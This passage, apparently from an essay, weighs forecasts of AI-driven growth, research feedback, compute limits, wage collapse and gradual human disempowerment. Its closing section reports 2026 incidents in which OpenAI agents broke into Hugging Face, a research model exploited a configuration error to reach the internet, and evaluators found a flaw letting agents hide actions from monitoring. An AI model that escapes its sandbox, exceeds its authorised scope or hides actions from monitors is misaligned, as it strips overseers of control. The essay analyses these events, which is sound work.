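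Other forecasts fall between these. RAND found that growth would average 3.8 percentage points a year higher if AI could fully replace workers than if it only assisted them. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) describes a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which full automation within 20 years raises growth to about 18%. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation sooner than Jones does and therefore forecasts a growth rate of at least 30% by 2040.

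| Forecast | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | AI takes over about 5% of tasks in ten years | Adds under 0.1 points a year to productivity growth |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | Machines improve as in private business since 1950 | Growth of 2.5% by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | All machines improve as in the computer industry | Growth of about 10% by 2040 |
| Korinek and Suh | Full automation within 20 years | Growth of about 18% |
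| Potlogea and Ho, using GATE | Enough computing power can automate any task | Growth above 20% with 30% of tasks automated |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | AI may come to replace most human labour | About even odds of growth above 30% by 2100 |

Most of the disagreement is about how many tasks AI will take over and how soon, which past growth rates can't settle. The low forecasts are reasonable if AI remains a tool for a limited set of tasks, but AI's recent progress makes that assumption harder to defend than it was in 2024. The high forecasts are right only if robots, factories and customers keep up with software, and I know of no forecast here that shows they will.

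### Building data centres and using them

AI already appears in output statistics, mostly because companies are building so many data centres for it. Construction and equipment count towards output in the year a company buys them, whether or not the data centres prove useful.

An AI building boom can raise growth only while spending keeps increasing. If AI investment rises from 1% of output to 2%, it adds up to one percentage point to growth that year. If it then stays at 2%, it adds nothing the next year, even though just as much building is going on.

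Jason Furman, a former economic adviser to President Obama, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of American output in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. The economy could still have grown without AI. The category includes ordinary computers and software, and Furman noted that interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower without the boom, which would have helped other industries. Many of the chips were also imported, so part of the spending raised production in Taiwan rather than the United States, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate output.

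The benefits of using AI should show up as higher productivity, or output per hour of work. American productivity grew by more than 2% in both 2024 and 2025, faster than in most years of the 2010s. That is consistent with an early effect of AI, but productivity growth also varies a lot from year to year for other reasons. Computers produced a larger and longer rise in productivity growth, to nearly 3% a year between about 1995 and 2004, but it then faded. A forecast made in 2000 by extrapolating that growth would have been wrong within a few years.

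When a technology's price falls, spending can also understate how much people use it. In Jones's slides, information technology's share of American output has stayed at roughly 3–4.5% since 1985, because computers got cheaper about as fast as people found uses for them. AI could follow the same pattern, with token prices falling while most spending goes to tasks that remain scarce. Low spending on AI would then be poor evidence that it does little work.

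### Physical ceilings

Neither historical trend can continue forever. People use energy at a rate of about 20,000 gigawatts, and the Earth receives about 9,000 times as much from the sun. If energy use grew by 3% a year, it would match all of that sunlight in about 300 years, and the waste heat would make the planet uninhabitable well before then. At 30% a year, it would take about 35 years. Energy limits therefore hardly matter for ordinary growth but would stop explosive growth within a few decades, unless output grew much faster than energy use.

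Output can grow for a while without using more energy, since better software or medicine needn't use more. But Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, pointed out in 2021 that even 2% annual growth becomes absurd if it lasts long enough. In a little over 8,000 years, it would multiply output by 10^70, roughly the number of atoms in the galaxy. Over periods as long as recorded history, assuming steady growth is no more natural than assuming acceleration.

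Electricity is a nearer limit on machine labour. If the brain does 10^15 operations a second, the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could at best match about 40 million brains, using about 750 watts for each. Matching the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers would take 2,700 GW, about three quarters of the electricity the world now generates. If chips became 40% more efficient every year, that figure would fall more than fivefold in five years, so electricity seems more likely to delay a large machine workforce than to prevent one. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who argue that land and energy will limit growth seldom calculate how much growth those limits would allow.

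## Does adaptation speed up when AI does the research?

In Simon's view, shortages end because inventive people find ways around them, so the number of such people limits how fast an economy can adapt. That number grows slowly. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates that American research effort grew about 5% a year between 1948 and 2014, doubling about every 13 years. A company can double its number of artificial researchers by buying twice as many chips, or by making its software twice as efficient and running twice as many copies on the chips it has.

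If AI researchers keep improving the software they run on, more copies of them can run on the same chips. Progress will keep getting faster only if research effort rises quickly enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

### A model of research

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. In the form that Erdil and colleagues use, it is

growth rate of A = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

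Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling research effort makes progress only 52% faster, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and research effort stays the same, each doubling of the level of technology lowers its growth rate by 29%.

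With human researchers, research effort S depends mostly on population and budgets. If S grows at a constant rate, technology eventually grows λ/β times as fast, a ratio called the returns to research. For example, if β is 0.5 and S grows by 5% a year, technology eventually grows by 6% a year when λ is 0.6 and by 4% when λ is 0.4.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that A is the efficiency of its software. Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, so S is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

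growth rate of A ∝ A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

If λ is 0.6, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 7%. If λ is 0.4, each doubling lowers it by about 7%. The table shows how much A multiplies if it starts out tripling every year and β is 0.5:

| Years | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 17 | 27 | 55 |
| 5 | 80 | 243 | 2,900 |
| 8 | 550 | 6,600 | 1.5 billion |

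With λ at 0.6, A follows the same formula as accelerating economic growth and would become infinite after about nine years, so something outside the model has to stop it. A modest difference in λ, equivalent to 6% growth instead of 4% with human researchers, determines whether progress accelerates without limit or gradually slows. After one year, the outer columns differ by only 13%, much less than the uncertainty in any measurement of A. Even in the slowing case, software becomes 80 times as efficient in five years.

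### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compares research effort with results in several industries. Doubling chip density at the usual pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chip researchers' productivity fell by about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an early version of the paper.

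*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) uses this evidence to argue that AI will not improve itself explosively. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest take longer and longer to catch. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. He attributes the difficulty to the problems, not the people working on them, so artificial researchers would face it too.

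Thorstad is probably right that ideas are getting harder to find, but they do so in every column of the table above, since β is always 0.5. The result depends on whether λ is larger than β. Chip density doubled about every two years, which is about 35% growth a year, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, which is about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives returns to research of about 5. So returns were far above the threshold of 1 even in Thorstad's main example of ideas getting harder to find. The same calculation for the American economy as a whole gives only 0.27.

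These ratios are crude because they assume that the researchers counted were responsible for all the progress. Chip designers also had better computers and borrowed ideas from other fields. Erdil and colleagues found that American research effort and productivity had risen together so steadily that 67 years of data provided only about three years' worth of information for estimating λ and β separately. They couldn't even rule out statistically that this measure of research effort had no effect on productivity.

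A US Census Bureau working paper, *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), disputes that new ideas are getting harder to find. In its data on American manufacturers, the returns to firms' research rose sharply from 1976 to 2018. The paper suggests that productivity growth stagnated because new inventions made rivals' technology obsolete sooner.

Software is a closer comparison for AI. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers have recorded its improvement since 2013. They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, which gives returns of about 0.83. With returns at that level, each doubling of efficiency would lower the growth rate by about 6% in the AI version of the model. The returns estimate has a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be slightly above 1.

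They measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran on the program each day. A test takes computing power as well as an idea, so the estimate may partly measure the value of extra computing. That makes it less useful for predicting what extra artificial researchers could do without extra chips.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of annual growth in algorithmic efficiency, ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, gives a range of three- to sixfold. Over five years, 1.5-fold annual growth would make algorithms about 8 times as efficient, and tenfold growth would make them 100,000 times as efficient.

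The estimates differ partly because they cover different stages of training. The 1.5-fold and threefold estimates cover only the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, while the tenfold estimate also covers later stages such as reinforcement learning. The record is clearer for a fixed goal, such as matching GPT-2 at predicting text. The compute needed to do that fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

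Efficiency has also improved faster for large models than for small ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues summarise, estimated gains of 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. This suggests that some new methods pay off only with a lot of compute. An extreme version of the idea is

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until someone supplies more compute. Reality is surely less extreme, but training compute grew during the whole period in which researchers measured these gains. Extrapolating them to a fixed stock of chips assumes that they did not depend on that growth.

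### Does AI research need more chips?

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, so a lab could have millions of artificial researchers waiting for chips. Whether this shortage would stop progress depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power. Extra researchers soon add little if the elasticity is low, but if it is high, they can replace many experiments with more careful thought.

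The table shows total research effort when the number of researchers rises and the chips for experiments stay the same. It assumes that the two inputs start out equally important, and sets the initial effort at 1:

| Researchers | Elasticity 2.58 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.75 | Elasticity 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 4.6 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 100 times as many | 35 | 10 | 4.5 | 1 |
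| 1,000 times as many | 330 | 32 | 6.0 | 1 |
| Unlimited | No limit | No limit | 8 | 1 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how growth depends on the elasticity. If it is above 1, growth accelerates whenever λ exceeds β, as in the simpler model. If it is exactly 1, λ times labour's share must exceed β. With λ at 0.6 and a share of one half, the product is 0.3, which is less than a β of 0.5, so growth slows. If the elasticity is below 1, research effort reaches a ceiling, and progress can explode only if ideas get easier to find. They consider that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have caused an explosion alone.

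They estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, computing got much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. In their baseline model, the companies responded by using far more computing per employee, which gives an estimated elasticity of 2.58.

In their other model, the useful quantity is the number of experiments a lab can run at nearly the size of its largest AI models. Those AI models kept growing, so the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages. The estimate is then about zero, so no number of researchers can replace the experiments.

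The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its computing between research and training in 2024, and they applied the same ratio to every company in every year. That effectively fixes the number of large experiments, so they warn that the estimate of zero could be badly wrong. The baseline estimate is also uncertain, since it drops to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing differently.

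Evidence from other industries suggests a value in between. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) estimates an elasticity of 0.7–0.8 between research equipment and research labour, using American patent applications from 1968 to 2019. If AI research is similar, the third column of the table applies, and artificial researchers could multiply research effort at most eightfold without more chips. With λ at 0.6, an eightfold increase would at first make progress about 3.5 times as fast, but progress would then slow as ideas got harder to find.

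Labs also avoid many large experiments by running small ones and predicting what would happen at full size. If a run a thousandth of the size gives a reliable answer, a lab can test a thousand times as many ideas. A constant advantage of this kind wouldn't change whether growth explodes, but if AI systems doing the research kept getting better at such predictions, the number of ideas a lab can test could keep rising.

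### How much AI research does AI do?

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, and outsiders can check little of it. Cunningham and colleagues collect the main figures from 2026:

| Source | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff's own estimate of how much AI raises their productivity | About 4-fold |
| Anthropic | Lines of code added per engineer per day, 2024 to spring 2026 | Up about 8-fold |
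| Anthropic | Research decisions in which Claude beat human researchers | 64% in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models |
| OpenAI | Share of research computing used by AI to write code for its own staff | Up 100-fold in six months |
| METR | Technical workers' own estimates of their productivity gain | 1.4- to 2-fold |

All of these measure something narrower than progress in AI. An engineer who adds eight times as much code may be writing longer programs or running more experiments that fail. Workers can also misjudge how much a tool helps them, and a 2025 METR study found that AI made experienced programmers less productive. OpenAI's 100-fold increase is in a share, which can't exceed 100%, so the share must have started at 1% or less.

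The models' skills are uneven too. They generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to make a program run better, but often fail at complicated debugging. Genewein and colleagues say the automation of AI research has only just begun.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI would have to help research for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They multiply the returns to research by how much research effort rises with each extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, and by the number of points that more efficient algorithms add. Progress accelerates by itself if the product exceeds 1.

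They set the returns to research at 1, meaning that tripling research effort triples efficiency, because both seem to have tripled each year. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. If each point raises research effort by 15%, seven points roughly triple it, which is just enough to triple efficiency again, so 15% per point is the threshold for efficiency gains to sustain themselves.

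Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain in engineers' productivity is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. The estimate assumes that productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported. The researchers conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

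This conclusion depends on the uncertain growth of algorithmic efficiency. Keeping their other assumptions, including that research effort triples every year, gives different thresholds:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Returns to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

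At the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would be more than enough. But 9% is probably too high, because research requires more than people's time. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour's contribution matches that share, a fourfold gain in people's productivity raises research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point, which is below the threshold in every row.

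But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If productivity doubled over the last four points, accounting for half of the gain, the recent rate would be about 19% per point, or 6% after allowing for labour's share. The feedback is probably still too weak, but a few more generations of models could change that.

Feedback that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress. If staff and chips keep growing, feedback eventually multiplies the growth rate of efficiency by 1/(1 − L), where L is the product of the three numbers. A gain of 9% per point makes L about 0.56 and growth 2.3 times as fast, while a gain of 3% makes growth about 1.2 times as fast. METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled therefore doesn't show that feedback there can sustain itself.

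*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction with a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Each improvement leads to others, and their effects compound if the number is above 1. Each cycle of development takes time, so the number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate. Progress can also be rapid while the number is below 1.

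Even self-sustaining acceleration might be brief. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which a model's total compute is the sum of what two necessary processes use, and AI can improve only one. If both use the same amount at first, cutting one to zero only doubles overall efficiency. A similar problem arises if AI can do only some research tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore distinguishes running more artificial researchers on the same chips from reducing the share of tasks that only people can do. If the tasks are hard to substitute for one another, extra artificial researchers soon add little unless that share also falls.

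### Factories and other slow steps

Better research can produce a chip design in a day, but someone still has to make the chip. Thorstad borrows an argument from Philippe Aghion and colleagues that a process can't run faster than its slowest parts allow. If AI eliminates a fraction f of the time a process takes, the process becomes 1/(1 − f) times as fast, however capable the AI is. Eliminating half of the time makes it twice as fast, and eliminating 90% makes it ten times as fast.

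Suppose a new chip factory takes three years to build, and AI cuts that time by 90%, to about three and a half months. Demand that grows 2.5-fold a year would then rise by about a third during construction, instead of nearly 16-fold, so a tenfold speed-up would solve most of the problem.

But AI may be unable to remove nearly that much. If a factory takes one year to plan and design and two more to construct, equip and test, eliminating the first year makes the whole process only 1.5 times as fast. Demand would still grow more than sixfold before the factory opened. Robots might shorten the other two years, but building the robots and their factories would take time first.

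Thorstad lists other slow steps, including mining and generating energy. He accepts that AI might speed them up, but not that it could make them all thousands of times more efficient overnight. This is a good argument against explosive growth in the physical economy, but a weaker one against rapid progress in software, which needs no new factories as long as researchers can keep improving what runs on existing chips.

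### Which shortages could research ease quickly?

Research could probably ease a data shortage faster than other shortages, because most of the remedies are software. AI systems can write practice tasks, check the answers and look for methods that learn more from the same text. If training sets grew 2.5-fold a year, a method that needed only a tenth as much text would postpone a shortage by about two and a half years. Cunningham and colleagues expect better filtering of web text to bring only a one-time gain, but think AI could help design better practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Progress would be slower in fields such as medicine, where checking an answer may take a laboratory experiment or a clinical trial.

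Research can ease a shortage of computation much faster than a shortage of chips. A developer can install a better algorithm on all its existing chips within days, which has the same effect as owning more of them. So far, the algorithmic improvements found by AI itself have often been small. Whitfill and Wu mention that in 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%. But small savings accumulate. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and software together make a fixed AI task at least four times cheaper every year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

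More memory chips are harder to get, because expanding the supply takes new factories.

For electricity, the fastest remedies are again in software, such as code that needs less computation per task and training runs that can pause when the grid is busiest. Inventors can do less about the wait for turbines and transformers, and less still about local opposition. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s report that Americans' objections led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

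Faster research would change which shortages matter most. Efficiency gains in software would come first, and construction, permits and physical experiments would delay a growing share of the remaining work.

### Why better research raises demand

The same research also makes chips and power more valuable. If better software doubles the useful work a chip can do, companies can earn more by using it and have reason to pay more to rent it, which is the Jevons effect again. Running artificial researchers and their experiments also takes chips, so a lab with more of these researchers will usually want more computing power.

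A more capable model brings in more revenue and investment, which the developer spends on chips and data for the next model. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic feedback adds to the feedback from research. If research alone gives a value of 0.56, growth can still sustain itself if spending on chips and data contributes another 0.44. They expect the economic feedback to work more slowly. It also depends on factories and power stations, so it would increase the pressure on the inputs that research can't supply quickly.

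The shortage of chips could therefore worsen even if AI greatly reduced the computing each task needs. If the world's computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and software lets each chip do three times as much work, the total work it can do grows 7.5-fold, which is less than the tenfold growth that Epoch AI estimated for token demand. If both rates continued, the ratio of capacity to demand would fall by 25% every year, even though software was improving much faster than Simon's miners ever improved their methods.

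## Does adaptation by AI still protect people?

In Simon's examples, the people who overcame a shortage were mostly those it had hurt, such as builders short of copper. Ordinary people shared in the benefits because the economy depended on their work and on what they bought with their wages. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the United States, consumer spending equals about 70% of output, and workers have received about 60% of output for more than a century.

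If AI does the research, the investing and eventually most other work, an economy could overcome shortages faster than ever and still leave people without what they need. Two of the five conditions for adaptation would then be in doubt: that those who respond to a shortage gain from doing so, and that people can survive their errors and correct them.

### Who gains when machines do the adapting

Suppose a company owns a team of artificial researchers that could cut either the cost of heating homes or the cost of cooling data centres by a tenth. If households spend $70 billion a year on heating and data centres spend $30 billion on cooling, heating would be more profitable to work on, because customers would save $7 billion instead of $3 billion. If the figures were reversed, the company would do better to work on data centres, even if people's homes were very cold. The company still gains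 by responding, so the fourth condition holds in a narrow sense, but the gain no longer comes from helping the people who are short of heating.

Errors may also get harder to correct, because thousands of copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake at the same time. People need influence to correct an error they have noticed. Customers can stop buying, workers can strike and citizens can protest, which works partly because firms and states depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could lose this influence permanently.

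### How machines could outbid people

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, shows how wages could collapse while output soars. His simplest model is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

where Y is output, A is technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. Labour includes both people and any machines able to replace them. At first such machines cost more than their work is worth, so nobody builds them, and wages rise with output per person. Once they pay for themselves, firms keep building them until the last one earns just enough to cover its cost. A person competing for the same work can't earn more than that, so wages fall as fast as the price of computers.

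Hanson assumes that computer prices halve every two years. With his other settings, growth rises from about 4% a year to 45%, compounded continuously, and output doubles about every 18 months. The table applies those rates to someone who earns $50,000 from work and $1,000 from investments when machines start replacing people, and who keeps the same share of the world's capital:

| Years | Output (start = 1) | Income from work | Income from investments |
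|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $50,000 | $1,000 |
| 2 | 2.5 | $25,000 | $2,500 |
| 5 | 9.5 | $8,800 | $9,500 |
| 10 | 90 | $1,600 | $90,000 |

This person's total income falls by almost two thirds in five years, then recovers. Someone with no investments ends up with $1,600 a year in an economy 90 times as large.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, add competition for resources in fixed supply. They borrow from Thomas Malthus, who thought that population grows until food is scarce. Machines use energy, silicon and aluminium to make more machines, more efficiently every year, while the food and housing needed to raise a child stay about the same. At first people benefit, since machines mostly need materials such as silicon that few people want. As the machines multiply, their demand raises the prices of land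 and energy until people with ordinary incomes can't afford them. In this account, the human population shrinks without anyone having to starve, because more and more people decide that they can't afford children.

Simon would expect high energy prices to bring new supply, and Korinek and Stiglitz accept that AI might remove one resource limit after another. But new supply doesn't help people much if more machines use it up, just as extra food once led to larger populations instead of richer ones.

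All this is some way off. Data centres still use a small share of the world's electricity, and the rise in some American household bills is at most a mild early example of it.

### Institutions that need people

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from markets to governments. States have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, which has given people some bargaining power even where they couldn't vote, since even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey. The exceptions are rentier states, which live on oil revenue or similar income, so their rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and give less attention to everyone else. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might treat its people the same way, and with automated police it would have less to fear from protest.

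Nobody has to plan this, because a firm that keeps people in charge of every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and governments worry about falling behind other countries. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live well but decide less and less. In the worse one, people struggle to get necessities even though the economy is rich.

Oil states are only suggestive evidence. Norway has earned oil money for decades and stayed a democracy, probably because it already was one when it found oil. Retired people are another encouraging case. They do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. But those democracies still need workers, who expect to retire themselves. No state has ever been able to do without people altogether, so there is no past trend to extend in either direction.

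*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming uninterrupted technological progress, which they do. A long interruption would give people time to change laws and divide up property. But the argument depends only on AI eventually doing most work better and more cheaply than people, however long that takes.

### Ownership, taxes, work and control

Hanson argues that people as a group could get very rich if they kept a constant share of all capital. In the table, investments bring in more than work after five years. Bet On It's *What the Future Holds* sums this up as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", meaning that robots would earn only their upkeep, while people would live off their land, their capital and the robots they own.

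People own capital only on average, which weakens this reply. Many households have almost none, and they depend most on wages. Owners might also sell. Korinek and Stiglitz expect machines to earn more from land than people can, and so to outbid them for it. They suggest limiting people's right to sell to machines, which would create a kind of human "reservation", and giving people permanent rights to energy or an income that keeps pace with resource prices.

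Governments could also tax the gains. When machines can supply any amount of labour, most of the benefit goes to owners of whatever remains scarce, such as land. Taxing land does little damage, because its owners can't respond by producing less of it. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore find that a government could, in theory, easily make everyone better off. Kulveit and colleagues object that citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Their objection is a good reason to give people property they keep, while they still have bargaining power, instead of relying on payments that a later government can stop.

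Work might not disappear either. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, expects people to earn wages even when machines can do everything. Someone who does a job frees the computing power that a machine would have needed for it, and that computing power is worth something. In Restrepo's model, average wages end up higher than before such AI existed, but workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero. The share is at most

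h/(Q + h)

where Q is the world's computing power and h is the amount needed to do all the work that people can do. If the two are equal, workers get at most half of all income. If Q then grows 2.5-fold a year, they get less than 0.2% after seven years.

Workers do better in Restrepo's model than in Hanson's partly because the models make different assumptions about scarcity. In Restrepo's model, output eventually grows in proportion to computing power, with no shortage of land or anything else to slow it, so each unit of computing power keeps its value, whereas in Hanson's, each extra machine adds less output than the one before. Trammell and Korinek find that full automation could raise or lower wages, depending partly on how important natural resources are. The higher wages in Restrepo's model therefore don't address Korinek and Stiglitz's worry that land and energy will run short.

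People may also want some services only from other people. If such services keep a fifth of labour's former share of output, wages in Hanson's model grow by about 30% a year instead of halving every two years. Restrepo doubts that this preference would last. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better machine doctor because it lacked the human touch.

All of these replies assume that people control what AI does. Korinek and Stiglitz note that the most intelligent have not always held the property rights, and that people could threaten to switch machines off. But they compare people facing far more intelligent machines to a two-year-old trying to enforce property rights against adults. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even obedient machines wouldn't be enough to protect people, because each could do what its owner asks while competition between owners pushes everyone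 else aside. Obedience would still help a great deal, since it would leave decisions to owners and governments, whom other people can at least try to influence.

### Failed forecasts of doom

Many people dismiss such worries because of Ehrlich. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compares him with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, and declares that history will prove both men wrong. This is a reference-class argument, which judges a case by the record of similar cases:

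1. Nearly all past predictions of catastrophe have failed.
2. Warnings about AI are predictions of the same kind.
3. So warnings about AI will very probably fail too.

Astral Codex Ten complains that people often argue from a single example, usually overpopulation and once the safety of coffee, and leave out most of the record. A long record is better evidence than a single example, but it can show only so much.

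Imagine 1,000 new technologies, of which 50 are catastrophic, and experts who warn about 45 of those 50. How seriously to take a warning depends on how often the same experts warn about the 950 harmless ones:

| Share of harmless technologies they warn about | False alarms | True alarms | Chance that a warning is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 50% | 475 | 45 | 9% |
| 90% | 855 | 45 | 5% |

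Someone who trusts the experts and then learns about their many false alarms should lower their estimate from 32% towards 5%, moving down the table. In the bottom row, the experts' warnings carry no information, so the estimate is the same 5% as before any warning. False alarms can't justify going below 5% unless the experts warn more often about harmless technologies than about catastrophic ones. It makes sense to ignore people who warn about everything, but their warnings aren't evidence of safety. The 5% is invented, and a real figure would have to come from evidence about AI itself.

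The second premise is also doubtful. *Ehrlich and the Collapse of Civilization* (2018) argues that a failed forecast is a reason to doubt the forecaster's next one, which may rest on the same false premises, but doesn't prove it wrong. Ehrlich underestimated how well people would adapt. A forecast that AI will soon run out of electricity may repeat that mistake. Kulveit and colleagues don't make it, because they consider what happens to people when adaptation succeeds without human involvement.

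As for the first premise, if a technology had killed everyone, nobody would have survived to record it. People looking back will therefore always find that no technology has done so, even if some came close. This weakens the historical record as evidence about extinction, but not as evidence against Ehrlich's predictions of famine, because people would have survived a famine and recorded it.

People also prevented some predicted disasters by acting on the warnings. *Ehrlich and the Collapse of Civilization* gives the example of the year 2000 computer bug, which programmers spent years fixing. The ozone treaty is another example. The paper makes the same point about the Green Revolution, but Ehrlich can't take credit for that, because Indian farmers were already planting the new wheat when his book came out.

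Both objections are sound, but anyone could use them to excuse any failed alarm. The Edgy Optimist's *False Prophets of Doom* points out that present facts can never disprove a warning about the future. Pessimists Archive quotes Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, who asks how many years must pass without the world ending before people accept that the reason for expecting it to end was wrong.

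One answer is to look for predictions that could turn out false. If action prevented a disaster, for example, places that didn't act should have suffered more. Some countries that spent little on the Y2K bug had few serious failures, which suggests that the alarm was at least partly exaggerated. Forecasters who expect AI to push people aside can likewise say what should happen first, such as a fall in consumers' share of spending. Yudkowsky once gave children conceived in 2022 only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. That prediction has a date, around 2028, but "a fair chance" is so vague that the children's survival wouldn't refute it. Pessimists Archive's claim that history will prove him wrong is no easier to test, since it has no date.

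### Limits that people choose

A company's decision can interrupt a trend, just as a shortage can. News outlets reported three such decisions by OpenAI in 2026, none of which was caused by a shortage of chips, power or data. In August Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September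 that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The pauses were too short to show up in the trends. If time horizons double every 3.6 months and all progress stops for 11 days, the best model's horizon would be about 7% shorter than without the pause, a difference far smaller than the measurement error. A one-year halt would leave the horizon at about a tenth of the length it would otherwise have reached. If a developer shelves a release instead, a chart of released models can flatten while the developer's internal models keep improving.

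The September pause is modest evidence that people can still correct errors made by AI. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found before it resumed training. But The Straits Times also reports that METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

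Korinek and Stiglitz doubted in 2017 that anyone could halt AI progress, partly because a graduate student in a garage might build the first superhuman AI. The largest training runs now need huge numbers of chips and a lot of power, which are hard to hide, so governments could probably enforce a limit on them more easily than on a student in a garage. But better algorithms would weaken the limit every year. If the compute needed for a given result falls 2.5-fold a year, then five years from now a developer restricted to 10^27 FLOP could achieve what takes about 10^29 FLOP today.

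O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, want lasting limits, including caps on resource use, in an economy that aims for enough for everyone instead of endless growth. A cap on electricity holds however efficient chips become, so it would prevent the Jevons effect from raising total use. It would also slow useful work, and a country that adopted one alone would probably lose data centres to its neighbours. O'Neill and colleagues argue that the matter is urgent by extrapolating the trend in time horizons to 2030, when they conclude AI will be about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4. This treats the length of a task as if it measured ability directly.

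Extrapolation can help people choose a limit, because it helps them estimate what will happen without one, how much a pause would delay, and how long they have to prepare. It is a poor guide to whether anyone will stop. Two pauses and a shelved release, all at one company within about two months, are too few to estimate a rate. Forecasts can also change decisions. If a forecast of dangerous AI by 2028 persuades governments to restrict training, it may turn out wrong because people believed it.
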